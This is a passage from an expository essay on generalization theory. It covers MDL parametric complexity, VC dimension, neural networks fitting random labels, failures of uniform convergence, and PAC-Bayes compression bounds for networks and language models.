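Suppose the learner must choose between this class and one that contains only the fair coin. The second class has complexity 0 and always needs 1,000 bits. If 520 tosses land heads, the best-fitting coin needs about 998.8 bits and the first class about 1,004.2, so MDL selects the fair coin. MDL selects the first class only if at least 543 tosses land heads or at least 543 land tails. Within the first class, the same 5.3 bits are added for every coin, so a coin with probability 1/2 has no advantage over one whose probability of heads takes a million digits to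 write down.

### Forty-five distributions for one

For a finite class, parametric complexity is at most log₂ of the number of hypotheses, and it approaches that value as the sample grows. The nine coins have a complexity of about 1.08 bits for two tosses, as if there were only 2.12 coins, because it is hard to tell the coins apart from two tosses. For 1,000 tosses, the complexity is almost log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Grünwald therefore interprets parametric complexity as the logarithm of the number of hypotheses that one can distinguish with a sample of that size.

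The same interpretation extends to many classes with continuous parameters. If a class has k parameters, collectively written θ, and meets certain regularity conditions, then for large samples

COMP ≈ (k/2)·log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √det I(θ) dθ

Here I(θ) is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the probabilities of the data change when the parameters change. The integral is a kind of volume. Regions of parameter values that give nearly the same predictions add little to it. For a coin with probability θ of heads, I(θ) is 1/(θ(1 − θ)) and the integral is π, which reproduces the formula for tosses.

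Stevens's and Fechner's laws have the same first term. If the noise has variance 1 and Stevens's exponent b stays below 3, the second term is larger for Stevens's law by 3.804 in natural logarithms. Since e^3.804 is about 45, Stevens's law contains about 45 distinguishable distributions for every one in Fechner's. You can't see this difference from the parameter count, which is two for both laws, or from the length of the formulas, since Stevens's takes fewer symbols to write. Romeijn's term "inherent complexity" fits the difference.

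MDL selects Stevens's law only if its best curve makes the data more than 45 times as probable as Fechner's best curve. If the noise has variance 1, the sum of squared errors for Stevens's curve must be lower by about 7.6. When Fechner's law generates four measurements, the sum for its best curve averages only about 2, so MDL will rarely select Stevens's law. The required margin stays the same as the sample grows, while real differences in fit grow in proportion to the sample size, so the correction matters mainly for small samples. The approximation is also least certain for small samples, although Grünwald cites experiments in which it was reasonably accurate for small samples from regression models like these two.

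*The Use of MDL to Select among Computational Models of Cognition*, by Myung, Pitt and colleagues in the same research group, tests how often the method finds the class that generated the data. It compares two theories of how people combine cues, such as the sight and the sound of a syllable. If each cue alone supports an answer with strength 0.9, the linear theory averages them and predicts that answer with probability 0.9. The fuzzy-logical theory multiplies the evidence and predicts the same answer with probability 0.99. Both theories have the same number of parameters, but the fuzzy-logical theory has about 6,248 times as many distinguishable distributions.

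| Theory that generated the data | Sample size | Correct choices, counting parameters | Correct choices, MDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | 49% | 100% |
| Fuzzy-logical | 20 | 100% | 89% |
| Linear | 150 | 83% | 100% |
| Fuzzy-logical | 150 | 100% | 100% |

Results for the simpler class improve, but results for the more flexible class get somewhat worse in the smaller samples. The two methods gave similar results for two theories of categorization whose complexities differ by a factor of only 1.8.

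*The Stochastic Complexity of Spin Models* (2018) examines models from physics in which two-valued variables interact. Models with the same number of interactions can differ in complexity, and the difference depends on how the interactions are arranged, not on how many variables each one involves. A model with only pairwise interactions is therefore not necessarily simple.

### Comparison with VC dimension

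Parametric complexity, like VC dimension, is a property of a whole class of hypotheses. A class with one member has complexity 0 whatever that member is, and adding hypotheses never lowers the complexity. Parametric complexity depends only on the probabilities the hypotheses assign to the data, so reparametrizing the class does not change it. Sterkenburg trusts VC dimension because it is robust in the same way.

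For ordinary classifiers, COMP exactly equals Balduzzi's empirical VC entropy. We can treat a classifier as a hypothesis that gives probability 1 to its own labelling of the sampled papayas and 0 to every other. The best fit is then 1 for each labelling that the class produces and 0 for the rest, so the sum is the number of labellings the class produces. COMP is the logarithm of this number, which is how empirical VC entropy is defined.

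Outside this special case, the two measures have different requirements and guarantees. Parametric complexity is defined only for hypotheses that assign probabilities, so a curve such as a·x^b has no parametric complexity until someone specifies the noise. It also depends on the sample size and, for curves, on the values of x in the experiment. The NML guarantee holds for every data set, without assuming independent draws from one distribution, but it concerns code length on those data and does not bound true risk.

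No method can learn a class of infinite VC dimension, but a class with infinite parametric complexity can be easy to learn. Suppose that papaya weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 grams and an unknown mean. The average of 100 weights estimates the mean with a typical error of 10 grams, whatever the mean is. If the sample average must lie between 0 and 2,000 grams, the parametric complexity for 100 weights is about 6.3 bits. With an upper limit of 20,000 grams it is about 9.6 bits, and with no limit it is infinite, because the class fits data equally well wherever the average falls.

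### What the learner has to choose again

The simplest repair is to restrict the parameters, but Grünwald and Roos find this unsatisfactory because it is unclear where to put the boundaries. The psychophysical laws have this problem too, because in both the volume grows with the square of the highest permitted value of a and is infinite if a has no limit. The difference of 3.804 makes sense only if both laws have the same limit, which then cancels out. Yet a is the sensation at intensity 1 in Stevens's law and the increase in sensation per unit of ln(x + b) in Fechner's, so there is no obvious reason for a common limit. Doubling the limit for Stevens's law alone would raise the difference by ln 4, or about 1.39. Stevens's law would still be the more complex, but it would have about 180 distributions for each one of Fechner's instead of 45.

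Another repair puts back a short first part of the code, in which the learner states a range for the parameter, chosen from a list of increasingly large ranges. The learner then encodes the data with the NML code for that range. For normal distributions, the resulting code is only slightly longer than it would be if the right range were known in advance. But ranges centred on zero favour means near zero, so a set of temperatures would get a different code length in degrees Celsius than in kelvins. Grünwald acknowledges a slight preference of this kind in all the repairs he discusses in detail.

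Grünwald and Roos's more general solution is a luckiness function v, which gives each hypothesis a non-negative number before the data arrive. P(D|H)·v(H) replaces P(D|H) in the definitions of the NML distribution and COMP, and a suitable v makes the sum finite. If the hypotheses form a list and v(H) is 2^−L(H), maximizing P(D|H)·v(H) is the same as minimizing L(H) + L(D|H). The old two-part code is therefore a special case, and the arbitrary choice of its first part becomes the choice of v.

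The learner faces the same choice when comparing infinitely many classes. If every hypothesis forms a class of its own, all complexities are 0, and refined MDL would select whichever hypothesis gives the observed data probability 1, which is the subfamily problem again. To fix this, Grünwald adds the length of a code for the class's position on the list, about 2 log₂ k + 1 bits for class number k. This length is usually negligible next to COMP for classes that contain many distinguishable hypotheses, but it is the only penalty for classes with one member.

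Grünwald's tutorial claims that refined MDL avoids the arbitrariness of the two-part code, but only for finitely many well-behaved classes. The 2019 review is more cautious and accepts that the choice of v "often contains a subjective element". Grünwald and Roos maintain that v need not express a belief. A learner may give sparse hypotheses a high value in the hope that they will predict well from little data, while expecting a richer hypothesis to predict better eventually. When a constant v gives infinite complexity, they recommend a default in which the learner sets aside the first few observations and lets v(H) be the probability that H gives them. For the papaya weights, setting aside one papaya is enough to make the complexity finite, and the code length of the remaining weights is the same whichever papaya the learner chooses.

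## Neural networks that can fit random labels

A neural network can have millions of parameters, often many more than there are training examples, whereas Stevens's and Fechner's laws have two each. The network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes on the sum, typically replacing negative sums with zero. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each of which reduces the error on a few examples.

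Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several standard networks on photographs with their true labels. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. Their smaller data set, CIFAR10, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The table gives their results without regularization.

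| Network | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | true | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

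When labels are random among ten classes, no classifier can be expected to do better than the 10% test accuracy of guessing. A larger network still reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels for ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So the networks learned the pattern that remained and memorized the random labels. Regularization made only a modest difference. Adding cropped copies of the photographs and penalizing large weights raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%.

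### What random labels do to a capacity bound

A bound based on VC dimension holds for every distribution, including one with random labels. On that distribution, the trained Inception network has an empirical error of 0 and a true risk of 0.9. Any valid bound on the gap between the two for a class containing such networks must therefore be at least about 0.9 at 50,000 examples. The same bound applies when the labels are true, so it guarantees only that the network does no worse than guessing, although the actual gap is about 0.14.

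Training has produced networks that fit random labels, so the class still contains them when it is restricted to networks that training can reach. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, conclude that even this restricted class is not simple.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2m + d weights can produce any labels on m examples with d features each. They choose a direction along which no two examples share a position, and give each example one hidden unit that outputs zero until just before that example. They then set the output weights in order of position. Each unit affects only its own example and later ones, so its weight can correct that example's label without changing the outputs for earlier ones. For CIFAR10, with 50,000 training examples and 2,352 numbers per cropped photograph, this takes 102,352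 weights.

These results are compatible with the fundamental theorem. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, the Inception class is finite, and the finite-class formula applies. With 50,000 examples, the formula gives a useless bound of about 19 on the gap, and lowering the bound to 0.1 takes about 1.8 billion examples. With fewer examples than that, the theory offers no useful guarantee for the whole class over all distributions, but a network can still do well on the one distribution that photographs come from.

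There is also little doubt about the network's accuracy. Sterkenburg notes that a trained hypothesis is fixed before anyone tries it on separate test data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. With 10,000 test photographs, the gap between the network's test error and its true error rate is at most about 0.014 at 95% confidence, even though the network has 1.6 million weights. But capacity bounds give no reason, based on how the network was trained, to expect the low error.

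### When uniform convergence fails over good classifiers

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) prove in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that restricting the class further, to the networks that training reaches when the labels are true, can still fail to explain generalization.

Their main example is a linear classifier. Suppose each papaya has one useful measurement and a million useless ones, and write its label y as +1 or −1. In a sample of 1,000 papayas, the useful measurement is 2y/√1000. The useless ones are random noise with mean zero, scaled so that their squares add up to about 32. The classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight and predicts the sign of the total. Training starts with every weight at zero and takes a single step, which sets each weight to the sum, over the sample, of its measurement times the label.

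Multiplying the classifier's total by the true label gives a number that is positive when the prediction is correct. The useful measurement always contributes 4 to this number. The useless ones together contribute about 32 for a papaya in the sample, because the weights include that papaya's own noise. For a new papaya, they contribute a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.

| Papaya | Useful part | Useless part | Prediction |
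|---|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 4 | about 32 | correct |
| New | 4 | usually between −2 and 2 | nearly always correct |
| Mirror image of one in the sample | 4 | about −32 | wrong |

The mirror image of a papaya has the same label and useful measurement, but its useless measurements have the opposite sign. The classifier mislabels only about one new papaya in 26,000, but it mislabels every papaya in the mirror image of its training sample.

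Uniform convergence can ignore a share δ of all possible samples. The gap between true risk and empirical error must be small for every remaining sample and every classifier that training produces from one of them. A sample and its mirror image are equally likely, so ignoring up to a quarter of all samples leaves some pairs intact. A classifier trained on one member of such a pair has a true risk near 0 but an empirical error of 1 on the other member. The bound therefore cannot be much below 1, even though every classifier in the class has a low true risk.

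Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units trained to tell apart points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as the sample grew. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network mislabelled all the moved points. They conjecture that training finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny irregularities near the training points.

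Some bounds measure the size of the weights instead of counting them. For a five-layer network trained on handwritten digits one example at a time, quadrupling the number of training examples cut the test error almost in half but made these bounds about 2.6 times as large. This problem was less severe when each training step used more examples.

In the linear example, uniform convergence fails in the harmless direction, since the classifier's empirical error on the mirror sample is far above its true risk. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their proof applies only to two-sided bounds, not to purely one-sided ones, but say they know of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided.

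One reply, *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019), applies uniform convergence to a substitute for the learned classifier. The substitute is related to the original but fits the sample less closely, and it belongs to a class with a small gap. The paper then bounds the original classifier's risk in terms of the substitute's.

In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) keep the learned rule but consider only rules that fit the sample perfectly and have small weights. This would also remove the obstacle in the papaya example, because a classifier that gets the whole mirror sample wrong does not fit it. Zhou and colleagues study a noisy regression problem and partly concede the criticism by proving that ordinary two-sided convergence cannot explain success there. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021)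 notes that their positive result covers one particular setting.

### Perfect fit and the return to single hypotheses

A rule interpolates if it fits its training sample perfectly. Statisticians long took this as a warning sign, and bounds on the gap between true risk and training error reflect the same concern. If 5% of all labels are wrong at random, every rule has a true risk of at least 5%, so an interpolating rule has a gap of at least 5% at any sample size.

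Yet interpolation is often harmless, which researchers call benign overfitting. As Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, Mikhail Belkin and co-workers found in 2019 that test error can fall, rise and then fall again as a class grows, peaking where the class is just large enough to fit the sample perfectly. This pattern, called double descent, appeared in neural networks, decision trees and other methods. Critics replied in 2023 that the second descent disappears for several of the non-neural methods when capacity is measured differently, but they did not examine deep networks.

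In a 2021 analysis, Peter Bartlett and colleagues split an interpolating rule into a simple part that predicts and a spiky part that fits the remaining noise without much harm to prediction. In the papaya example, the useful weight is the simple part and the million useless weights are the spiky part.

If many rules in a class fit the training data perfectly and only some predict well, the capacity of the class cannot explain why training returns a good one. Researchers therefore began to study the properties of the rule that training picks. Belkin proposed that successful methods choose the smoothest function that fits the data, and called this "a very pure form of Occam's razor". Zhang and colleagues show that, among linear rules that fit the data perfectly, stochastic gradient descent starting from zero picks the one whose weights have the smallest sum of squares.

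However, small weights do not reliably indicate low test error. On handwritten digits, a rule of this kind had a weight size of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the images, the weight size rose to 390 and the test error fell to 0.6%.

### The length of a compressed network

PAC-Bayes bounds offer a more rigorous way to judge single networks. Fix a probability distribution P over hypotheses before seeing the data. After training, choose any distribution Q and draw a hypothesis from it for each prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every Q at once:

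R(Q) ≤ E(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) )

R(Q) and E(Q) are the average true risk and empirical error under Q. KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) under Q, which is large if Q gives high probability to hypotheses that have low probability under P.

If Q always picks the same hypothesis h, then KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h)). As before, let P(h) be 2^−L(h), where L(h) is the length of h in a prefix-free code fixed beforehand. The weighted bound for a single hypothesis then gives, in the one-sided form that Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, use,

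R(h) ≤ E(h) + √( (L(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

At 32 bits per weight, the small Inception network takes about 53 million bits to store. With CIFAR10's 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, an error term of 0.5 requires a code of about 36,000 bits, which means compressing the network by a factor of almost 1,500. An error term of 0.1 allows only about 1,440 bits.

If a class of networks can fit random labels, a capacity bound is uninformative for every network in the class, but this bound depends on the code length of the individual network. A list of 50,000 random labels in ten classes contains about 166,000 bits. Anyone who has the photographs can recover the labels from a network that fits them, so such a network almost certainly has a code at least nearly that long. Its error term is about 1.07, and because an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound correctly gives no guarantee. A network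 trained on true labels may have a much shorter code, even though it belongs to the same class.

The first useful bounds applied to modified networks. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy calculated bounds below 1 for networks with many more weights than training examples, but the weights were drawn at random for each prediction. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces the later work on compression. In 2019, Wenda Zhou and colleagues shortened the code describing a network by removing weights or storing them less precisely, and obtained bounds below 1 for ImageNet.

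In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained tighter bounds by training networks whose weights all depend on a much smaller set of adjustable numbers, so that only those numbers need coding. Their distribution P gives more probability to networks of low Kolmogorov complexity, which they bound from above by the length of the network's compressed file.

### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss, the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to the correct token, has no upper limit. In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues extended the compression bounds to such losses and combined their restricted training with a method that makes only low-rank changes to a model's weights.

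In 2025 Marc Finzi and colleagues derived a bound for the average loss per token. With a slight smoothing of the model's predictions, the true loss exceeds the training loss by at most

C·ln V + (Σ + √2)·√C

Here V is the size of the vocabulary and Σ measures how much the loss varies. C is essentially L·ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens. Finzi and colleagues stored each weight in 4 bits and considered compute-optimal models, which are trained on about 20 tokens per weight.

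At 20 tokens per weight, C depends only on the number of bits per weight. The table uses a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and leaves out Σ, so the actual limits are somewhat higher. A model that guessed uniformly would have a loss of about 10.8.

| Code | C | Limit on the gap, without Σ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits per weight | 0.139 | 2.03 |
| 1 bit per weight | 0.035 | 0.64 |

Qiu and colleagues encode a network in about 1 bit per weight by recording how it learned instead of its final weights. A student network generates candidate batches of text, using a random number generator with a known seed. A teacher network that trains on real text accepts one of the candidates, by a rule that makes the accepted text a random sample from the teacher. The student then trains on that text, and the process repeats. Anyone with the seed and the list of accepted candidates can rerun the process and recover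 the student exactly, so the list is a code for the student. Each entry takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, which is small if the two networks make similar predictions.

Qiu and colleagues use this code to obtain the tightest bounds so far for compute-optimal models with up to billions of weights. Larger models can be compressed into fewer bits than smaller models with the same loss. For compute-optimal models, the number of bits per weight falls as a power of model size, so the bound on the generalization gap would approach zero if the trend continued.

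The bound also reflects memorization. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the code grew faster than the loss fell. The bound was lowest after about one pass through the data. Finding the list of accepted candidates can take impractically long, so Qiu and colleagues calculate the code's length without producing it, which is enough because the bound requires only that the code exists.

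### The trained network and its substitute

A compression bound applies to the network that the code describes. If the weights are rounded, this is the network with rounded weights. In the 2026 method, it is the student, and Qiu and colleagues state that the teacher has no such code. In Lotfi's restricted training, by contrast, the short code describes the trained network itself, up to rounding.

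In the papaya example, setting the million useless weights to zero leaves a classifier with a single weight, which has a short code and a tight bound. Nagarajan and Kolter object that this does not fully explain why the original classifier predicts well, and they prove that two-sided uniform convergence cannot extend the bound to the original.

Another way to connect the two is to measure how often they disagree. If M is the trained network and h its substitute, then

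R(M) ≤ R(h) + (the probability that M and h give different labels)

Fresh unlabeled examples are enough to estimate the last term, and 10,000 of them estimate it to within about 0.014. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) applies this idea to language models. It takes the bound for a sparse substitute and adds the measured difference in loss between the model and the substitute.

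Someone with fresh labelled examples could measure the true risk of M directly, without the substitute h. The substitute is more useful for explaining M. If M and h almost always agree, the short code of h describes most of what M does on ordinary data, and the rest of M's complexity hardly affects its predictions.

### Simple functions from random weights

Compression bounds are tight only if training finds networks with short codes. Chris Mingard and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), argue that networks favour functions with short codes even before training. They study Boolean functions, which give a yes-or-no label to each combination of yes-or-no features. Seven features have 128 combinations, so a function of seven features can be written as a string of 128 labels, and there are about 3.4 × 10^38 such strings.

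The complexity measure is named after Lempel and Ziv, who devised a well-known way of compressing files. It counts roughly how many new patterns appear as one reads the string of labels from left to right. The count is very low for a function that gives every combination the same label and high for a typical random string.

In experiments, networks with random weights show a strong bias toward simple functions, computing them far more often than complex ones. If all functions were equally likely, such a network would practically never compute a very simple one. Mingard and colleagues consider whether the bias could be an artefact of their complexity measure, and report similar results with other measures, such as how often a function changes its label when one feature changes. The bias breaks down for some unusual activation functions and settings.

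The bias relates two description languages. Each network design defines one, in which a function f takes about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce f. The Lempel–Ziv measure is the other. The two largely agree, which is a discovery about networks because no theorem about learning requires it.

Suppose a network with random weights has a probability of 2^−100 of computing the true rule. A search that draws such networks until one fits the sample will, with high probability, end within about 4 × 2^100 draws. The draws do not depend on the data, so the search amounts to returning the first rule that fits from a fixed list. By the finite-class bound, about 740 examples are enough for 10% error at 95% confidence, although no computer could finish the search. The guarantee depends on how probable the true rule is under random weights, so it would be the same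 for an equally probable rule with a long Lempel–Ziv description.

Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2024. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) explain in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that functions a narrow network can compute occupy a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible weights. *Deep lifts* (2026) addresses deep networks with continuous weights and noisy labels, which earlier proofs did not cover.

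Mingard and colleagues treat ordinary training as if it also drew a random network from those that fit the sample. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) uses the same assumption in a PAC-Bayes bound that reproduces how the error of real networks falls as the sample grows. The bound depends on the total probability of all functions that fit the sample, so it does not involve the description length of the function that training returns.

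### Whether generalization needs a new theory

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that existing theory covers these findings. He thinks it was a mistake to judge a class by its size, because a learner can use an arbitrarily large class if it also prefers some hypotheses to others. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias. He says that a flexible class, a requirement to fit the data and a preference for simple solutions are enough to reproduce benign overfitting.

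Belkin, by contrast, considers explanations based on classical bounds "implausible, if not outright impossible" for interpolating methods and calls for a new theory of induction. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that Wilson and Belkin both rely on a preference for simple individual functions, although no theorem shows that functions that are simple in this sense generalize better.

Wilson is right that the mathematics is not new. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, his main theorem is essentially the weighted bound in *Understanding Machine Learning*, which appeared two years before the random-label experiment. That bound connects the code length of a single network to its true risk, which narrows the gap they describe. They reply that the bound is tight only if networks that fit the data have short codes under the chosen distribution, which is an assumption about the problem. But the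 bound for structural risk minimization is also tight only if an early subclass contains a good hypothesis. Neither method explains why the choice the learner makes in advance suits the data. Belkin's call for new theory is strongest on that question and on why training finds networks that fit the data and have short codes.

The choice made in advance is again how to divide a total weight of at most one among the networks, and any other networks given the short codes would have the same bound. Ebtekar and colleagues note that every probability distribution amounts to a preference for simplicity in some code.

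In the student-teacher code, the sender and receiver agree beforehand on the student's initial weights, so describing the untrained student takes no bits, even if it has a billion weights. Qiu and colleagues generate these weights from a seed, but the guarantee would be the same if the weights came from a billion dice rolls and both sides kept a copy. The untrained student would then have a short code only for someone who has the copy, as with the tables filled in by coin tosses.

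In practice, a good code often contains knowledge about the task. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) considers bounds for choosing a language model's prompts. Because the number of possible prompts is so large, an uninformative distribution over them can make the bound worthless when data are scarce, but one that captures the structure of the data can tighten it.

Lotfi and colleagues attribute the success of their codes to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real data sets. A particular preference matches that structure better in some tasks than in others. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Damien Teney and co-workers, who trace the usual simplicity bias to units that replace negative values with zero. Networks built from these units are nearly optimal for classifying images but less suitable for other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.
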